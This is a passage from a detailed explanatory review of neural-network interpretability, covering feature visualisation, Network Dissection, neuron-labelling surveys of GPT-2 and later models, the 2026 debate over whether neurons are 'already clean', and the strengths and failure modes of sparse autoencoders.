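They therefore also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They compared the activations produced by each category's synthetic image with those produced by photographs of the same category. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for photographs of different categories. The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

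Geirhos and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They compared images for the last layer only, and participants in an earlier study by Borowski and colleagues used synthetic images to predict the same network's responses to photographs with 82% accuracy. The synthetic images therefore contain usable information about strong responses, even if the network processes them differently from photographs before producing those responses.

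### What a maximum leaves open

There is also a mathematical limit on what these pictures can reveal. Many different neurons can share the same most and least activating images. Imagine two neurons that look at only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

*f* = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and *g* = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂

*f* and *g* both reach their minimum of 0 when the pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when they are white, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, *f* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1, a difference nobody could predict from the visualisations. Limiting the image's length, as Erhan and colleagues did, would separate these two functions, because different images would then maximise them. But a neuron deep in a network is more complicated than a weighted sum, and its behaviour away from its maximum can vary in many more ways.

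Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their activations can predict a new image's activation by guessing the halfway value, which is wrong by at most half the neuron's range. For neural networks, including trained ones, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees become possible with strong extra knowledge, such as a low limit on how quickly the activation can change as the image changes.

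The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out people predicting well on average in the networks they have tried. It also assumes one image for each extreme, while the experiments usually provided nine. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations, always alongside real examples, to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means.

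## Surveys of how many neurons can be given a meaning

In the two-photograph task, people could pick out a neuron's strongest responses about 80% of the time, but they didn't have to say what the neuron represented. In a survey, a person or a program tries to describe every neuron in a layer or in a large sample, and counts how many of the descriptions prove accurate. This count needs a baseline, such as the same count for arbitrary directions in the layer. If those directions are just as easy to describe, individual neurons are not especially interpretable.

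### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison by eye. Write φ(*x*) for the list of activations that an image *x* produces in a layer. They searched a set of images for the ones with the highest values of

φ(*x*)·*e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is a list with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else, so that the product is the activation of neuron *i*. Then they replaced *e*ᵢ with a random direction *v* and searched again. They did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron, and they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

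A handful of top images is a weak test of what a neuron represents, though. Images at the far end of any direction are likely to have similar representations, so they often look alike. A viewer who sees eight white flowers will think of a theme even if the direction doesn't track white flowers in the rest of the data.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used labelled images instead of a human viewer to identify what neurons respond to. They assembled more than 60,000 images in which people had marked nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark which pixels belong to the concept.

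For each channel, they found the activation that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region above that threshold. Then they compared the marked region with each concept's labelled region:

overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

with both counts taken over the whole data set. A channel counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

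That threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared 8 pixels (8/192 is just over 0.04). But the threshold can't be much higher for common concepts. If sky fills 10% of the pixels and a channel marks only 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.05 even when every marked pixel is sky.

In AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and their parts. This agrees with the pictures in earlier work, but here the labels were assigned automatically. Bau and colleagues also checked these labels against people's descriptions. The middle column of the table counts the channels with a human description that other people accepted, and the last column gives the share of those channels whose automatic label people also accepted.

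| Layer | Channels people could describe | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 71% |

By this count, people could describe about three quarters of the neurons in the fifth layer, and the program gave acceptable labels to a little over half of the layer's neurons.

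In the same paper, Bau and colleagues quantified the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues had made by eye. They took the 256 channels in the fifth layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation to their activations. Later layers can undo the rotation, so the rotated layer is just as useful for recognising scenes. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was only partial.

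So the neurons in this layer lined up with human concepts much better than random directions, as one would expect if the function *g* favours the axes. The images that Szegedy and colleagues collected may have looked coherent anyway, because a direction's top images can look similar even if the direction doesn't match any concept across a data set. The rotation test doesn't show whether some other, carefully chosen set of directions would match even more concepts than the neurons do. It also counts only properties that were on the list of labels.

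### A neuron for cats and cars

The overlap score can also hide part of what a channel responds to, because it gives each channel only the label that overlaps most. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a channel in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, that responded to several things. Channel 55 of layer 4e, written 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called neurons like this polysemantic.

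It became the standard example, and popular explanations such as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to introduce the idea that networks store many concepts in few neurons. Researchers who study circuits regarded it as an open question whether all neurons were like this. *curve detectors* argues that a complete account of a network might be possible if every neuron were meaningful, but grants that some are not.

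### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. These layers alternate with others that move information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 307,200 neurons are far too many for people to describe, so *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used a newer model, GPT-4, to describe them.

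GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation printed next to each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then received only the description and new passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at every token. The description's score was the correlation between the estimates and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

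About 5,200 descriptions, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, only about 730 did. A correlation of 0.7 means that the estimates account for about half of the variation in the activations (0.7² = 0.49).

A description can score poorly if it leads GPT-4 to place a neuron's activation just one token away from where it occurs. Suppose that a neuron responds to the second "the" in "the crew launched the boat today" because this helps to predict "boat". Its activations over the six tokens might be 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. If the description is "boats", GPT-4 would probably estimate 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The description has the right topic, but the correlation is −0.2. A low score can therefore come from a poor description, from a poor estimate based on a good description, or from a neuron that has no simple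 description. Human contractors' descriptions also scored poorly, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's descriptions were the only problem.

Many people took the 1.7% as a measure of how unreadable neurons are. It was one reason the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on both the cat-and-car neuron and the GPT-2 survey. In October 2026, he withdrew the conclusion usually drawn from them. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons do have a recognisable job and that researchers mistook the faults of old tools and old network designs for a basic property of neural networks. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

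He begins with neuron 4e:55. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he looked at the familiar images again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both pointed ears and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push its activation the other way, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. If this is right, the neuron looked polysemantic only because people tried to describe it with nouns.

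For odd neurons that don't respond to a single underlying shape, Cammarata proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern early in training and later adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Another neuron, in a large language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of seemingly random characters from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained words with "pr".

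Superposition can put unrelated features in the same neuron, whereas recursive generalisation groups features that the network treats as similar. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, he saw them begin responding to related subjects rather than unrelated ones.

He also added later improvements in network design to InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of those in the modified network easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to cars in general, while in larger ones several neurons responded to particular kinds of car.

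The redesign is his strongest evidence against superposition as the cause of the mess in InceptionV1, because he changed the design without changing the number of neurons. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, it should have remained. But the result still depends on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from two surveys. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with related secondary functions. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

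A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because ReLU never outputs a negative number. In many newer language models, however, a neuron multiplies two quantities, and the product can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. The two signs have opposite effects on the next layer, and Cammarata counts them separately.

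Counting poles gives a higher percentage than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job, the share of neurons whose poles both have one job could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neuron. Even a neuron in that share may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles separately is reasonable, since anyone who can see the sign can tell which job the neuron is doing, but it is a different count from the one in 2023.

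### From 1.7% to 70% in the same network

The GPT-2 XL figure rose because the tools and the standard changed. Both figures concern the same network, so the rise can't come from newer models having neurons that are easier to interpret. It is also too large to be sampling error, which with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. In 2023 a description had to predict activations token by token, well enough to account for half of their variation. In 2026 a neuron's meanings, judged mostly from its stronger activations, had to amount to a single meaning. A neuron such as the one that responds just before "boat" could easily pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one.

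Better tools surely account for some of the difference. Cammarata's audit software looked only at the text before a token, so it reported unrelated functions for a neuron related to the Titanic. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". But the two percentages don't show how much of the rise comes from better descriptions and how much from a less strict standard for saying a neuron has a meaning.

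Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the standard is too low. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. For instance, "diy" and "do it yourself" could reasonably count as one meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" look more like two, even if we know how the neuron acquired them.

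Cammarata largely concedes that the number is imprecise. He says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and that he included it because early readers wanted a rough figure. Weak activations tend to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He cares more about that than about whether a neuron has one meaning or two.

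A hidden theme could make sense of a strange list. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But it is risky to ask only whether a mixture is arbitrary, because an imaginative person, or a language model with time to think, can find a theme in almost any list. The V-shape reading is better because it rules things out. A neuron for V shapes should not respond to a snail's shell, for example. The reading would be better still if someone had chosen the test images knowing the hypothesis but not the activations.

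### Predictions instead of judgements

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), answers some of this by testing predictions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

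Random text is a fairly easy test of a neuron's description. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention the region. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, because they fit the broader description but not the narrower one.

A second test, much more demanding than recognising a passage, measures how much the errors in a description affect the network's performance. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which raised the loss, and then put in activations that a model had estimated from the description alone. Where the neuron's activation was strong, these estimates reversed 73% of the recoverable increase in loss. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

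These results mostly cover strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus with an experiment in which setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero at each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They report that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the others, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

The 92.2% figure does not hold for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep when its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. The share was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the experts that Tigges and colleagues studied. So in Gemma 3, a description that covers only the strongest few percent of activations would leave out more of what matters. The larger models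 needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation of a single output from the largest model would therefore have to include more neurons, even if each one is easier to describe.

### Describing what a neuron does

The surveys so far describe a neuron mainly by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the neuron's activations did not mention John.

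Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for explaining a single output, but it does not make the neuron's inputs easier to summarise, so it would not help much in predicting when the neuron will be active.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about a similar model, Qwen3.8-27B. He sorted neurons by how much they contributed to abstract patterns such as "tipping point", to topics such as ecology, and to languages. Very few were specific to a single pattern or topic. The set for one pattern contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and silencing it could make the model misname a text's pattern while still naming its topic. Silencing an equal number of random neurons had no such effect.

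He doesn't disclose how he built the map of neurons, which makes his claim about individual neurons hard to assess. Some of the model's answers also suggest that silencing neurons damaged it more broadly. Without the "tipping point" neurons, it described a sensible passage about collapsing ecosystems as "Ecological Nonsense". In any case, a neuron that contributes to several broad categories can still detect one specific feature. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, it helps to recognise both cats and cars, and a chart of its contributions would show both.

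Researchers still disagree about the causes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that language models use something like superposition in the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too damaging. If so, most of Cammarata's findings about neurons could hold, and researchers could still need other methods for the rest of the network.

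### A fair comparison

The dispute over what counts as one meaning would matter less if both sides used a blind test. The test would compare a random sample of neurons with an equal number of random directions from the same layer. A person or model who does not know which is which would write a description of each. A second person or model, who sees only the description, would predict activations on new text, including weak activations and passages that nearly fit the description. If the predictions were much more accurate for neurons than for random directions, the neurons' meanings would not be just themes that a clever reader can find anywhere. Scoring the 2026 descriptions of GPT-2 XL with the 2023 method would also show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% remains when the standard is the same.

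Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. Scores for written descriptions need the same baseline, because readers can't judge a score of 95% without knowing what a random direction would get. In 2023, Bills and colleagues made this comparison in one layer of a GPT-2 model. Descriptions of neurons scored about 0.15 on average and descriptions of random directions about 0.06, both of which are poor scores.

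Nanda's other objection would remain even if neurons clearly came out ahead. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal this. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3.8-27B has 1.1 million neurons, so if 2–4% of its poles were as obscure as those in Cammarata's audit, that would be roughly 45,000 to 90,000 poles. That may be acceptable for finding out what a network usually does, but it may not be for ruling out something rare.

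In the same GPT-2 layer, Bills and colleagues also started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to make their descriptions score better. The average score rose to about 0.72, nearly five times the average for neurons. The comparison is biased in favour of these directions because the search optimised them for that score, but it suggests that searching can find directions that are much easier to describe than a typical neuron.

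## Sparse autoencoders as a way to find readable features

Bills and colleagues improved their random directions one at a time, guided by how well GPT-4 could describe them. A sparse autoencoder searches for a whole set of directions at once, without using descriptions. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it has the same mathematical form as sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to photographs, but with activations in place of pixels. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, as in superposition, and only a few are present at a time, a sparse autoencoder might separate them.

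### Encoder, decoder and loss

The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, takes a list of activations *x* and computes a strength for each direction in the dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is a list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a bias. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds up the results (most versions also add a constant):

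*x*′ = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise the average of

|*x* − *x*′|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the strengths, pushing most of them to zero. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

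In an example with invented numbers, a layer has two neurons with activations (−1.3, 1.65), and the dictionary has three features. The encoder's weights are the same as the feature directions, every bias is −0.05, and λ is 0.1.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1.30 | 0 |
| B | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.54 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.05 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.23, 1.64), with a squared error of 0.005. The penalty is 0.205, so the loss is 0.210. Strengths of about 2.11 for B and 0.05 for C would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.217. The loss is therefore lower for a slightly wrong answer with one feature than for an exact answer with two. The penalty also makes the strengths too low, an effect known as shrinkage. Without it, the best strength for B alone would be 2.10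 rather than 2.05.

Researchers call the directions features, although the training doesn't guarantee that each one matches a property the original network represents. They label a feature the same way they label a neuron, by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the label is right, the feature should be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. Researchers can also set the feature's strength to zero or to a high value, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. This is a useful check because the autoencoder's training never uses the network's output.

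### A one-layer language model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion lists of activations and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features.

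One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model less likely to predict Arabic characters. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

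The researchers chose this feature partly because a program can easily recognise Arabic script. To judge more typical features, one of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not even guess what the feature or neuron represented. He was the only judge, and the sample excluded about 11% of the dictionary because those features were rarely or never active. In an automatic test, a language model used only a feature's description to identify which words the feature made more likely. Its accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

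Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models whose neurons would not need to be separated into features. Even when they ruled out superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were polysemantic. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for one context, the model predicts that word with certainty but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. The later Sparse Transformer, which allows eight neurons to be active at a time, had more readable neurons than this argument suggests.

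### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activations halfway through the model, from the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on them. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

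One feature in the largest dictionary responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can steer the model's output towards the bridge, but not how much it affects ordinary answers, because the value used was far outside its normal range.

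A feature for addition provides more specific evidence. It was active on code for functions that added two numbers, including those that called another function to do the adding, but not on functions that multiplied. The researchers then gave the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and held the addition feature at five times its maximum activation. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

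Of the sampled features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Automatic descriptions predicted the activations of random features significantly better than those of random neurons. Cammarata's argument that older tools made neurons look messier than they are may apply to the second comparison.

### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers had already catalogued many of InceptionV1's neurons by hand, which gave them something to compare a sparse autoencoder's features with. One well-studied family detects curves. Each neuron in it responds to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the features on computer-drawn curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features matched the known neurons,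 and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

The dictionary also split up a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The neuron consisted mainly of three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder. With a larger penalty, that feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples.

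### What the dictionary leaves out

When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss rose 21% as much as it did when they switched off the whole layer. A dictionary of 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

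Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. Larger dictionaries also contain many unused features. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest one were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers think finding every feature would take much more computing power than training the model did.

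### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries split concepts into more features. Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. Splitting can therefore uncover real distinctions, but it also means that the number of features for a concept partly depends on the size of the dictionary.

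Absorption is more harmful. It occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on inputs that fit both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because another feature represents that word.

This happens because the penalty favors a lower total strength. Suppose that the two properties have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1. Representing them separately requires a total strength of 2, but a single "lion" feature that points halfway between them requires only √2, or about 1.41. A detector based on the L feature would then miss "lion", and the feature's top examples would not reveal the problem. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the effect in Gemma Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders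 for Google's Gemma models, and found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary may therefore include more rare concepts but have less reliable general features.

### Different features from the same data

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two different lists of features, though the lists should match if the network had one true list and the method found it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched up the features and counted two as shared if both their encoder weights and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

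Among nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so each run probably misses readable features that another run would find. The low figures do not apply to every design. Autoencoders that penalise the strengths shared more features with each other than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries, found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

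### Good scores from random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on networks with random weights, and the same test works for dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a new autoencoder on it. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features from trained and random transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model used each feature's description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. Its accuracy was often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. It was near chance only in a control where a token's input numbers changed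 at random each time the token occurred.

A random network still receives the same input numbers whenever a word occurs, so a feature can respond reliably to that word and be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks remained tied to one or a few, a difference the usual score did not measure.

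In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from known directions. They placed 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 features, one for each direction. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

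They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders random. In one version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares their reported scores for fully trained and partly random autoencoders.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
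| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.8 limit leaves more room for learning than it seems. One of the layers tested has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any given direction perpendicular to the starting one. The close scores therefore show that a dictionary can do well on these tests even when its directions are badly off target, but not that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

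### Comparisons with simple probes

A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from a network's activations. Templeton and colleagues built very simple probes by subtracting the activations for a few examples without a concept from those for a few examples with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour in the expected way, even where the matching dictionary feature succeeded. They note that this result concerns probes built from very few examples.

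Sparse autoencoders have a worse record on practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which they generalised poorly or underperformed. When there are plenty of labelled examples, a probe has an advantage because it learns exactly the concept the user wants, which a dictionary may have split, absorbed or missed. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. For instance, nobody would have thought to collect examples of base64 strings that contain readable text.

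### Concepts on curves

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each concept has its own direction, and that moving further along it means more of that concept. Some concepts do not fit this description. Goodfire's 2026 overview, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, collects recent evidence that language models represent the months of the year on a circle and the years of history along a curve. Image models represent colours on smooth surfaces.

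Suppose a model places the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. Two numbers are enough to locate any month, but a sparse autoencoder might use twelve directions, one for each. The angles between these directions would show that the model arranges the months in a cycle, but the directions' labels would not, even if all twelve were accurate. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month and may not represent anything.

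Goodfire demonstrates the problem in a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the network produced garbled images, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place.

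Researchers found a curve in a language model that ran from words that rhyme with "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder used 23 features to reconstruct the curve. The features' labels included words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and the sides of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme. Even if every label was accurate, a person reading them would not have discovered what the features had in common.

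These are selected examples from a company that is developing an alternative method, and they do not show how many concepts are curved. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking down a model at scale, and says their features can be used to reconstruct curves. Templeton and colleagues had also found that features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. A group of neighbouring features may therefore be a better unit to interpret than a single feature, at least for concepts like these.

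### From features to computation

A sparse autoencoder of this kind learns from the activations of one layer, without using the weights that produced them or those the next layer applies to them. A readable dictionary can show that information about addition is present at that point in the network, and the experiment with the addition feature shows that this information can also affect the answer. Neither the dictionary nor the experiment shows how earlier layers compute that a function adds, or how later layers use that information to produce the answer 3.

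Templeton and colleagues took a step in this direction with a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones made the model favour "sad" over "happy". The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect. The most active features would have been a poorer guide. Excluding those that responded to the start of the text, the top three included the feature for wanting to be alone, but the other two responded to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

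This experiment ranked the features in one layer by their effect on one answer, but did not trace the steps between them. Some features may also be spread over several layers, so no single layer's dictionary fully contains them. Researchers try to trace the steps between features with attribution graphs, which link features across layers.

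## Interventions that test a proposed mechanism

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the steps by which a model reached an answer. Researchers test it by changing one step and checking whether the later ones change as predicted.

Interventions are necessary because two neurons can be equally correlated with an output when only one of them affects it. Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b* that are both 1 on photographs with grass and 0 on all others, and the network's score for "cow" is 2*a* + 0*b*. Either activation predicts the score perfectly. On a photograph with grass, setting *a* to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0, while setting *b* to 0 leaves it unchanged.

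An intervention can also miss a cause, because a neuron may contribute to an output even if removing it alone doesn't change that output. If the score is the larger of 2*a* and 2*b*, and neurons *a* and *b* are both at 1, switching off either one leaves the score at 2. Only switching off both lowers it.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, researchers run the network on a set of inputs and record a measure of its output, such as its accuracy. They then run the same inputs again, but overwrite the activations of the chosen neurons before the next layer uses them. The later layers compute as usual, and the change in the measure is the effect of the ablation. Careful researchers repeat the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, since removing any part of a network may do some harm.

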